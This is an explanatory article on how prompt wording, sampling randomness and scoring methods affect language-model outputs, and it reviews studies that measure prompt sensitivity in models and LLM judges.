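# User prompting, prompt sensitivity and the reliability of language models used without supervision

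## What a prompt does, and the argument that users must guide the model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A person or another program supplies a passage, called the prompt, and the model produces text to follow it, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. In the technical sense, the prompt is the model's entire input, which includes the user's request, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and any attached documents. In everyday speech, the word usually means just the question somebody types. Because the output depends on the prompt, many people argue that users must guide these models carefully and check the output.

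An early and much-disputed case is the opinion essay that the Guardian published on 8 September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" GPT-3, which OpenAI had released that year, generated the text. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) drew on the editor's note beneath the essay to describe how it was made. The newspaper asked for an op-ed of around 500 words, in simple language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and supplied an introduction for the model to continue. GPT-3 produced eight essays, and the editors cut and joined them into one. Amana Fontanella-Khan, who commissioned the piece, picked the "most thought-provoking" parts, according to *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020).

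People seem to have written some of the published sentences too. The supplied introduction contained the line "I am here to convince you not to worry", which also appears in the essay as Smith quoted it a year later in California Magazine. Liam Porr, the student who ran the model for the newspaper, told her that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim". His account seems inconsistent with the brief, at least for the opening.

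Commentators disagreed about what the episode proved. Albert Fox Cahn, in a follow-up piece for the Guardian that Smith quotes, called GPT-3 "useless without human inputs and edits". The media professor Charlie Beckett told Tobitt, more mildly, that such tools work best when "controlled and overseen by human journalists". The Guardian maintained that it could have run any one of the eight essays whole, but it did not publish them, so no outsider could test the claim. The case shows that people guided and edited the text, but not how much guidance and editing it needed.

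### From prompt to text

One brief gave eight different essays because of the way a model generates text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This continues until the software draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

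*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes each step as a weighted random choice under the control of a setting called temperature. If token i has the score z(i) and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and as the temperature falls towards zero the top candidate takes everything.

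A prompt shifts the odds of each possible token rather than selecting an answer. It affects every token the model generates, since it stays in the context throughout. Small chances of drawing a less likely token add up over a long text. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a 500-token answer would consist entirely of the most likely tokens less than 1% of the time. Each draw also constrains the later ones. As *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out, this is how a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, with nothing in the context to explain the difference.

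The same prompt often gives different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the text differs from that point on. The laboratory ran a large openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, as *GYROval* (2026) recounts. With software that removed the effect of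 batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

The effect of this randomness depends on whether one measures changes in the text or in its accuracy. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports repeated runs of identical prompts on two small models. At temperature zero, about 24% of runs gave distinct outputs on GPT-4o mini and about 9% on Llama 3.1 8B; at 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. Different text is not necessarily worse, however. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 generated test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. The success rate stayed close to 96% each time, although the test cases could differ, but three runs of one task are limited evidence. *M-GATE* (2026) cites work in which accuracy varied by a few points between repeated runs, most of all in reasoning models, where an early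 difference can grow over the long intermediate text they generate.

Users of recent models have little control over any of this. GPT-5 offers no temperature setting, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7 either. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, any response from that model can begin with "thinking" blocks, which are returned empty by default. The final answer then depends partly on generated text that the user did not write or see.

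### Instruction training and standing instructions

The first and longest stage of training fits a model to text from the internet. It does not train the model to follow instructions, so the model continues a request as it would any other passage. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that GPT-3, when prompted to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, returned more requests of the same form, including one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Such a list of exercises is a plausible continuation of a web page but useless as an answer. Early users worked around the problem by writing prompts whose natural continuation was the text they wanted. Gwern, a writer who published extensive early experiments with GPT-3, described this as a substitute for programming, in which one wrote prompts to teach the model the task.

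Instruction training moved much of that work to the developer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that OpenAI used, with a team of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings.
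3. The researchers adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, so that its outputs scored higher with the second model.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions narrowed the gap, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT in 71%. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI was testing its own models, though contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT still sometimes ignored instructions and could miss a false premise in a question.

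The training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the first stage, so OpenAI suggested that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but users found hard to bring out by prompting alone. If so, how much guidance a user must give depends partly on the model and can change from one release to the next. Advice from 2020 about how to word a request may address a difficulty that developers have since removed through training.

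Developers can also steer a model without retraining it, by writing part of the prompt themselves. A chat service can put standing instructions, often called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation to set the tone, for example, or list subjects to decline. The model processes these instructions together with the user's request, and the user may never see them. Some services also rewrite the request itself. Communications of the ACM's *Prompting Considered Harmful* names the image generator DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini as systems that have sometimes done so, not always visibly.

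### Unattended use, guidance and verification

The word "unsupervised" causes confusion here because its technical meaning has nothing to do with oversight. In machine learning, unsupervised learning is learning from data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. The title of OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, uses the word in this sense. In ordinary speech, an unsupervised system runs without a person in charge of it. The two senses are independent. GPT-3 learned mostly from unlabelled text, but the Guardian's editors watched over every paragraph of its output. InstructGPT learned from thousands of human demonstrations, but a customer could still have left it to answer emails overnight. A clearer name for the ordinary sense is "unattended use", which means using a model's output when no person guides the work as it proceeds or checks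 the result.

That definition and Beckett's phrase "controlled and overseen" both combine two activities, guidance and verification. Guidance is the task, context, requirements and corrections that a person supplies before or during generation. Verification is checking the finished output against something other than model-generated claims that it is correct.

Users can guide a model with little or no checking of its output, or check the output after giving little or no guidance. For example, a nurse who needs a leaflet on fasting before surgery might write a long prompt giving the operation, the patients' ages, the hours at which they must stop eating and drinking, and the reading level, then print the result without reading it. If the leaflet gave a wrong hour, the error would go straight to the patients. A colleague might type only "leaflet on fasting before surgery" but compare every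 line of the result with the hospital's protocol. He would catch the wrong hour, but he may also find that the leaflet is for adults when his patients are children, and have to start again.

Editing does not always include verification. Tobitt quotes Fontanella-Khan as wanting to capture the range of styles and arguments in the eight essays, which means choosing passages for their interest. The published essay closed with a quotation attributed to Gandhi, and picking the liveliest passages does not establish whether he said those words.

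### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for the common advice runs as follows.

1. A model's output depends on how the prompt is worded.
2. Models do not reliably supply what a prompt leaves out.
3. Users can supply it.
4. Models do not reliably signal their errors.
5. So, where errors matter, a person must guide the model and check its output.

Premise 1 is trivial if it means only that different requests get different answers. It matters if it means that two prompts with the same meaning can give different results, sometimes by a wide margin. Even this does not by itself show that users should guide the model, because if the effects of wording are haphazard, a user who rewrites a prompt may make it worse. *Prompting Considered Harmful*, an opinion piece by a computer scientist who works on both AI and interface design, makes much the same observation but argues that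 prompting is a poor interface that the industry should phase out, and that systems should take on more of the work, for example by asking users what they want. Companies still recommend prompting skill. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* tells start-ups that those with strong prompting practices move faster, but this is a seller's advice to its customers, and the passage gives no measurements to support it.

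Premises 2 and 3 concern missing content rather than wording. The nurse's colleague worded his request well enough but left out the children. Premise 3 is also too easily accepted, because a user can supply a requirement only if she has it in mind, and people often discover what they wanted when they see a draft that lacks it. Premise 4 concerns the finished text. A fabrication, meaning invented content presented as fact, can be as fluent as the text around it, and then nothing on the page helps a reader detect it.

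The conclusion claims both that a person must guide the model and that a person must check its output, but these claims rest on different premises. The case for guidance comes from premises 1 to 3 and assumes that what users add improves the result more often than it harms it. The case for checking comes from premise 4 and the fact that models make errors. It also assumes that the checker can catch those errors without so much effort that the model is no longer worth using.

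The premises also don't show that a person has to do either job. A developer's standing instructions can supply part of the guidance, and a program can run tests on code. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 4.7 handles long-running tasks and devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back. Whether that counts as verification depends on what the model checks its outputs against. A test that fails when the code is wrong provides outside evidence, but a model that only rereads its work may just repeat its earlier assurance that the work is correct.

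Either part of the conclusion can be true without the other. A pocket calculator needs exact guidance, because a mistyped sum gives a useless answer, yet hardly anyone checks its arithmetic. Translating a short notice into a language the user cannot read needs almost no guidance, but the user cannot spot mistakes in the result.

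## Prompt sensitivity: how it is measured and how large it is

Prompt sensitivity, the effect behind the first premise, is a change in a model's output or score when the wording or format of the prompt changes but its meaning does not. Researchers mostly study it with prompt templates, which are fixed wordings with a gap for the question. For example, they can give a model the same 1,000 exam questions twice, putting "Answer the following question" before each question the first time and "Choose the correct option below" the second time. Because the questions are the same both times, they cannot explain a difference in scores.

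### What the measures count

Suppose a researcher tries twelve templates and measures the model's accuracy with each. The simplest summary is the spread, which is the best accuracy minus the worst. But the spread depends on only two of the twelve templates, and trying more templates can widen it but never narrow it. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a template's accuracy from the mean, uses all twelve. If eleven templates score 80% and one scores 40%, the spread is 40 points and the standard deviation is about 11. If six score 80% and six score 40%, the spread is still 40 points, but the standard deviation is 20.

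People who compare models also want to know whether the order of the models holds. Spearman's rank correlation measures this for a pair of templates. With K models, and d(k) the difference between model k's ranks under the two templates,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d(k)² / (K(K² − 1))

The correlation ρ is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in reverse order. With four models, a single swap between neighbours gives 0.8. Researchers can then average ρ over all pairs of templates.

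These measures all start from a score for a whole set of questions. An answer flip occurs when the model answers a single question correctly under one wording and wrongly under an equivalent one. To find the share of questions with a flip, a researcher needs the mark for every question under every template, not just the total scores.

All the measures depend on the templates having the same meaning and on correct answers being marked correct however the model phrases them. Much of the disagreement about the size of prompt sensitivity is about the marking.

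### Early results

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 76 accuracy points in LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, when only the layout of the prompt changed. Later papers tend to repeat this figure. Each prompt held an instruction, one or more solved examples and a new case to solve, and the examples and their order stayed fixed. The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted layout. Such rules can change the label "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:", replace a space with a line break, or mark answer options with letters or Roman numerals.

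Running every layout on every case would have taken too much computation, so the researchers searched for the extremes with a method called Thompson sampling. The program keeps an estimate of each layout's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round, it draws one plausible accuracy for each layout, tests the layout with the highest draw on another batch of cases, and updates that layout's estimate. Half of the budget goes to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst.

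Over 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, a tenth of the widely cited maximum. The true spreads are probably larger, because ten layouts are a small sample. GPT-3.5, tested on a pool of 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse the order by at least two points. A layout that suited one model did not necessarily suit another, so Sclar and colleagues concluded that layouts may not be good or bad in themselves.

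Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instruction itself. GPT-3.5 generated the paraphrases, and human checkers removed those that were wrong for the task, about one in ten on one benchmark and one in six on another. That left roughly 240 wordings per task for a set of simple word puzzles and 175 for a set of harder reasoning tasks. The main experiment tested 16 open models, and a smaller one tested four OpenAI models.

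Kendall's W measures how well the rankings under all wordings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same ranking every time). On the ten word-puzzle tasks, W lay between 0.27 and 0.54. Only two of the 25 tasks in the two sets met the study's threshold for strong agreement. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models under one wording and ninth under another. Changing a single word could have large, opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by an average of 28 points and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

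Each of these scores came from only 100 cases, so it has a standard error of up to five points, and small gaps between wordings may be due to chance. The large gaps are too big to be explained this way, and they also appeared in bigger models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored only 9.38% with the worst.

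Some of the numbers look odd, however. Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two words was longer, and it scored 4% when the words appeared without quotation marks and 70% with them. Guessing would give about 50%, and a model that had merely become worse at the task should not fall so far below that. Either it was picking the wrong word almost every time or the scoring script was failing to recognise right answers. Mizrahi and colleagues traced an anomaly on another of the word puzzles mostly to an error in the benchmark's own script. On the reasoning tasks, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly, a method they call somewhat strict.

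### The scoring objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of marking produced much of the reported sensitivity. That sensitivity had surprised them, because instruction training exposes models to tasks phrased in many ways.

Benchmarks have commonly scored answers in two mechanical ways. One searches the model's output for an answer in a set form, and misses a correct answer in any other form. The other, common for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities the model gives to each option as the next piece of text and takes the most probable as its answer, so the model never writes one. This can go wrong if the model would naturally have begun with "The correct answer is". The options then all have low probabilities, and their ranking may have little to do with the answer the model would have reached. Changing the prompt template can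 alter how the model tends to begin, and so change the score even if the model would have reached the same answer.

The experiment used seven models: four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts into twelve templates, which differed in their instructions, in whether options had letters or numbers, and in how they asked for the response. The researchers ran the models on six benchmarks, always taking the most probable token. They marked the answers mechanically where they could, and also used Gemini 2.0 Flash as an LLM judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

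On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 model under mechanical scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge scoring instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. The lowest mechanical score is about what guessing gives on four options. A standard deviation can't be much more than half the range, here about 0.33, so a value of 0.28 means that the scores must have bunched near the two ends. This would be expected if mechanical scoring worked with some templates and failed with others.

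The average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on the same benchmark. The other benchmarks moved in the same direction, though not always as far:

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, mechanical scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
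| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations in the first three rows are based on the four open models. Those for NarrativeQA are based on four models that could handle its long texts, and those in the last two rows are based on all seven models.

The mechanical scorer for MATH uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, so it can accept a right answer in an unexpected form. Rankings on MATH were as stable with this scorer as with the judge, so mechanical scoring does not by itself make rankings unstable.

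The objection seems right about much of the early evidence. Sclar and colleagues took most of their results, including the 7.5-point median, from option probabilities, and they report even larger spreads when they instead matched the beginning of the model's text. But the objection does not explain all the instability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the four open models still had a rank correlation of only 0.50 when the judge scored their answers. Adding the three closed models raises this to 0.90, but a high correlation is easier to get when some models are clearly stronger than the rest.

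### Stable averages and changing answers

The last column of the table comes from a check that Hua and colleagues ran on the judge. For each benchmark, human annotators marked 600 answers from one model, covering 50 questions under all twelve templates. The annotators' verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Hua and colleagues took these marks as evidence that templates have minimal effect on whether an answer is correct.

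When people marked the answers, only 73% of the 300 questions got the same verdict under every template, and on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. These figures include questions that the model got wrong every time. Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of only half a point on ARC-Challenge, yet the verdict on its answers changed for 7 of the 50 questions that people marked.

A question is more likely to flip across twelve templates than when a user rewords a request once. Even if only one template disagrees with the rest on a question, 11 of the 66 possible pairs of templates differ. Since 27% of questions flipped, two templates picked at random must disagree on at least 4% of questions. The annotators' marks also give a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.81 across the templates, which implies that a random pair disagrees on at most about 9%. The same calculations give a range of 8% to 16% for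 GPQA Diamond. Some of these flips may be due to chance differences between runs, since each template produced only one answer per question.

It may seem strange that individual answers change while the average stays put, but the arithmetic is simple. Take 100 questions and two wordings, A and B:

- On 70 questions the model is right under both wordings.
- On 10 it is right under A and wrong under B.
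- On 10 it is wrong under A and right under B.
- On 10 it is wrong under both.

A model can score 80 out of 100 under each of two wordings of a prompt and still answer 20 questions correctly under only one of them. The spread and standard deviation of the scores are then zero, and if the same thing happened with every model, the ranking would not change either. With these scores, the number of questions whose result changes could be anywhere from 0, if the model missed the same 20 questions both times, to 40, if it missed a different 20 each time. No measure computed from the two totals can distinguish these cases.

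Benchmark developers usually care about the total score, because they want to know which model is better at science questions or whether this year's model beats last year's. Flips that cancel out don't affect that comparison, but they can matter to a user, who has one question and one wording. Suppose she asks about a drug interaction, and her question is one of the ten that the model answers correctly under wording A and incorrectly under wording B. If she chose B, she gets a wrong answer despite the model's 80% average, and she has no sign that another phrasing would have produced the right one.

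Before she asks, the user has the same 80% chance of a correct answer with either wording, so a wrong answer doesn't show that she should have worded the question better. Changing every prompt from A to B would correct ten answers and make ten others wrong. A user could benefit from this kind of sensitivity only if she knew in advance which wording suited which question, and she can't learn that from the equal totals.

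The choice of measure therefore depends on what someone needs to know, as Mizrahi and colleagues had already argued about scores. A company that puts one fixed template in its product can test many and keep the best, so it should compare models by their maximum accuracy. Someone developing a general model should report the average over many wordings. For a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

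combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a task about rhyming words, the model Falcon-7B-Instruct had a maximum score of 0.74 but an average of 0.17, which gives a combined score of about 0.32. The model would rank near the top for the company with the fixed template and do badly for the chatbot. The combined score uses only totals, so if two wordings had the same total, it would be the same whether they never disagreed or disagreed on 40 questions in 100.

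### Delimiters and clinical wording

Later work has also found large effects of formatting. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the spread was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. They could put any of these models first by choosing the character. The larger Llama was not less sensitive on a test of common-sense questions, where the 70-billion-parameter model had a spread of 40 points and the 8-billion-parameter model had a spread of 29.

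GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 78.6% with "@" between the examples to 33.0% with "?". Most of the 30 characters did little damage, though. GPT-4o's mean over all of them was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the result for "?" accounts for more than half of the variance. The remedy is also simple, as line breaks worked well as separators, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 points when the prompt named its separator.

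These results do not fully answer the scoring objection. Su and colleagues ran and marked the tests with the code behind a public leaderboard, not an LLM judge, so a model that departed from the expected answer format could have lost marks for correct answers. If a person reads the output, that is a fault in the marking. If a program reads it, that counts as prompt sensitivity, because a sentence is a failure when the program expects a single letter.

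A changed answer could do real harm in medicine, but the evidence from one recent test is weak. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded questions from a medical exam and put them to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models trained on medical text, with 100 samples for each kind of change. In the abstract, Alkaeed warns of models that change a diagnosis when the input is reworded and calls such unpredictability unacceptable. But in the results table, the share of responses counted as valid fell only from 98–99% to about 96% when medical terms changed, and to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed.

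Some of the fall may be due to changes in meaning rather than wording. A program chose the replacement terms by their similarity, and one of Alkaeed's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). A model should respond differently when a sentence's meaning changes. The models are also old, so although the paper gives some reason to test current systems on clinical wording, it can't show that they fail.

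### Judges that are themselves sensitive

If LLM judges are used to correct misleading scores, their own sensitivity to prompts matters. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures this sensitivity by giving 25 judges 880 items, with two differently worded instructions for each. One pair, for example, is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a demand for a yes or no.

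A judge may change its verdict even when the instruction stays the same, so they ran the wordings again unchanged. Their main measure is

ΔJSS = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording

A negative value means that rewording the prompt changes the verdict more often than repeating it unchanged does. This measures answer flips with the background noise removed, a correction that the human marking of the twelve templates did not include.

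Averaged over the judges, rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 5.7 points on factual accuracy, 4.5 on which of two responses people preferred, and 3.4 on which of two passages was more relevant to a query. Agreement fell by 18.1 points when the judge had to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Much of that drop comes from the five-point scale, where a small shift can change the rating. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the drop was 7.4 points.

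Models from the same company tend to behave alike, so the researchers also treated each company's models as a group instead of as independent evidence. On that stricter test, only the results for factual accuracy and coherence clearly exceeded two points, which they had set as the smallest effect that mattered. The benchmark also warrants some caution, because they withdrew an earlier version in which, among other faults, the correct candidate always came first, and nobody has independently checked that the 40 pairs of instructions in the new version mean the same thing.

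Recent models were fairly consistent on simple verdicts when the prompt was reworded. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same verdict on factual accuracy in 97.6% of cases across two wordings, compared with 99.2% when the wording stayed the same. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 96.0% and 99.0%, and for Kimi K3 they were 94.8% and 99.2%. Coherence ratings were less consistent. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same rating to 91.6% of summaries when the wording stayed the same, but to only 73.6% across two wordings, though it ran at its provider's default temperature while the other models ran at zero.

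This undermines Hua and colleagues' case less than it might appear to. Their judge had the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it, while the judges in *JudgeSense* had to assess facts or quality without an answer key. The instruction to their judge also stayed essentially the same while the twelve templates varied, so any sensitivity to that instruction would not have made the templates look more alike. When Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge instead, the results barely changed. The warning applies more to evaluations of essays, summaries or advice, where there is no answer key and a different instruction to the judge could have produced a different score.

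### Results on recent models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of current models in the answering role. It altered questions from existing benchmarks in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and ran them on open models and on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, and people checked some of them. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the altered question still contained all the information needed to answer it.

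The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, from the original question to the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Symbols or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
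| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Stray symbols affected the two commercial models much less than the small open one, which suggests that some of the formatting problems of 2023 have faded. The commercial models had no such advantage with typos. Paraphrasing, the change most like a user rewording a question, barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score. It lowered GPT-5's by almost six points, but Romanou and colleagues ran that model at its minimum reasoning setting, so it may do better in ordinary use. They also note that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and that its standardised prose may be easier for a model to handle than real people's rewordings.

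Letting the model reason step by step before answering helped accuracy more than stability. On three kinds of word-level damage, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop only from 2.8 points to 2.4. A single change still altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

These figures are mostly changes in total scores, so they give only a lower limit on how many answers flipped between right and wrong. A drop of 0.4 points under paraphrase could mean that the model lost four answers in a thousand and gained none, or that it lost 54 and gained 50. Romanou and colleagues also measured changes on the same question, which they say account for more than a quarter of the variation in the commercial models' scores. They ran each prompt only once, so some of that variation is chance.

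There seems to be no comparable test of how the flagship models released in 2026 answer questions. *JudgeSense* included 2026 models, but they returned a label from a short list, which is easier to keep stable than a page of advice. The other tests described here mostly use exam questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about the letters, plans and summaries for which many people use these models. For those tasks, two wordings of a prompt could produce different texts of similar quality, and there is no answer key against which to count changes.

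## Why equivalent wordings produce different answers

A model receives a prompt as a sequence of tokens, and two wordings of one question are two different sequences. The model's design does not guarantee that they will lead to the same answer, so the model has to learn from training that they are equivalent. Researchers look for signs of this learning in the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes, one for every token. The last token's hidden state in the top layer determines the probabilities of the next token, so two wordings that produce nearly the same hidden state there will get nearly the same continuation.

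### Shared words and shared meaning

One proposed explanation is that hidden states reflect the words of a prompt more than its meaning. A model might then represent "How do I get rid of a cold?" more like "How do I get rid of a cat?" than like "What helps with a runny nose and a sore throat?" According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Frederic Sadrieh's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Aissi and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 and found that models became more robust when their hidden states grouped prompts by meaning.

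Sadrieh tested whether better grouping would make answers more consistent. He trained two models with CoIN, which rewards a model for giving two wordings of the same question similar hidden states and different questions dissimilar ones. When he applied the reward at the end of the prompt, the gap between the two kinds of similarity was 0.61 in both models, compared with 0.21 and 0.08 under the original CoIN. But scores varied across wordings as much as before or slightly more, and the average score fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, although the test covered only one training method and two models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

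### The Taylor-expansion account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function. Its input is a hidden state h and its output is the logarithm of the probability of some next token y, usually the letter of the correct option. If two wordings produce the hidden states h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, gives

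log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient at h₀. It has one entry for each number in the hidden state, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes as that number increases. The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added up. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the result cannot exceed the product of the two lengths:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

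The first length measures how steeply the output responds to changes in the hidden state, and the second measures how far apart the two wordings are. If their product is close to zero, both wordings must give y nearly the same probability. In Llama3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance between wordings grew from almost zero to about 70. The product rose through the layers in all eleven models tested. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

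The account predicts that models with a lower bound are less sensitive. Within each model family, the average bound rose with a measure of how often answers changed between templates, but each family had only two or three models. The account also predicts that changes which move the hidden state further are riskier. Typos usually moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues similarly found that typos hurt commercial models more than paraphrases did. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether replacing words or shifting their positions matters more.

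The difference can be small even when the bound is high. If h₁ − h₀ is at right angles to g, the estimated difference is zero however far apart the wordings are. The straight-line approximation is also only accurate for small steps, and a distance of 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is unreliable too, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between two wordings even if the angle between them stayed the same.

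To test for a causal effect, Liu and Chu ran one wording through the model and replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from the other wording. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 when they did it three quarters of the way through. These differences correspond to probability ratios of about 12, 5 and 2. However, copying part of one computation into another should bring the outputs closer under almost any theory of sensitivity. The test confirms that the difference passes through the hidden states but doesn't explain why it arises.

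Their measure, the next token's score, also has a problem. Some of their twelve templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, so a letter is a more natural next token after some templates than after others. In all but two models, the template explained much more of the variation in this score than the question did. That may partly reflect how a reply begins rather than which answer the model would reach, an objection Hua and colleagues raised to scoring by option probabilities. The models tested are all open, have at most 4 billion parameters, and include GPT-2 from 2019.

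The bound also leaves out the direction in which a wording shifts the model's answers. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) think this direction needs explaining. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, they propose that wording changes which judgement the model treats as relevant, which information stands out, and what kind of task it takes the input to be. For example, they give a model the same pair of sentences with a prompt that emphasises either support or contradiction between them, and test whether its answers shift towards the emphasised label. These prompts differ in emphasis on purpose, so the design cannot show that equivalent wordings also cause such shifts. Their proposal may still explain some of the puzzling cases, because two templates that a researcher considers equivalent may emphasise different things.

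### Do better-scoring prompts vary less?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for patterns in a much larger sample. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions, for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, ten times. Each instruction got two rewrites of each kind: paraphrases, versions with irrelevant background, versions in a different style, vaguer versions, and versions with typos and bad formatting. With the originals, this gave 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus, a commercial model, answered them all, and Grok-4-fast scored each answer from 1 to 100, with the most weight on accuracy and relevance.

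For each instruction, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of its eleven scores, then fitted a line through the 12,000 pairs:

mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in the means. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that prompts with higher average performance are more robust.

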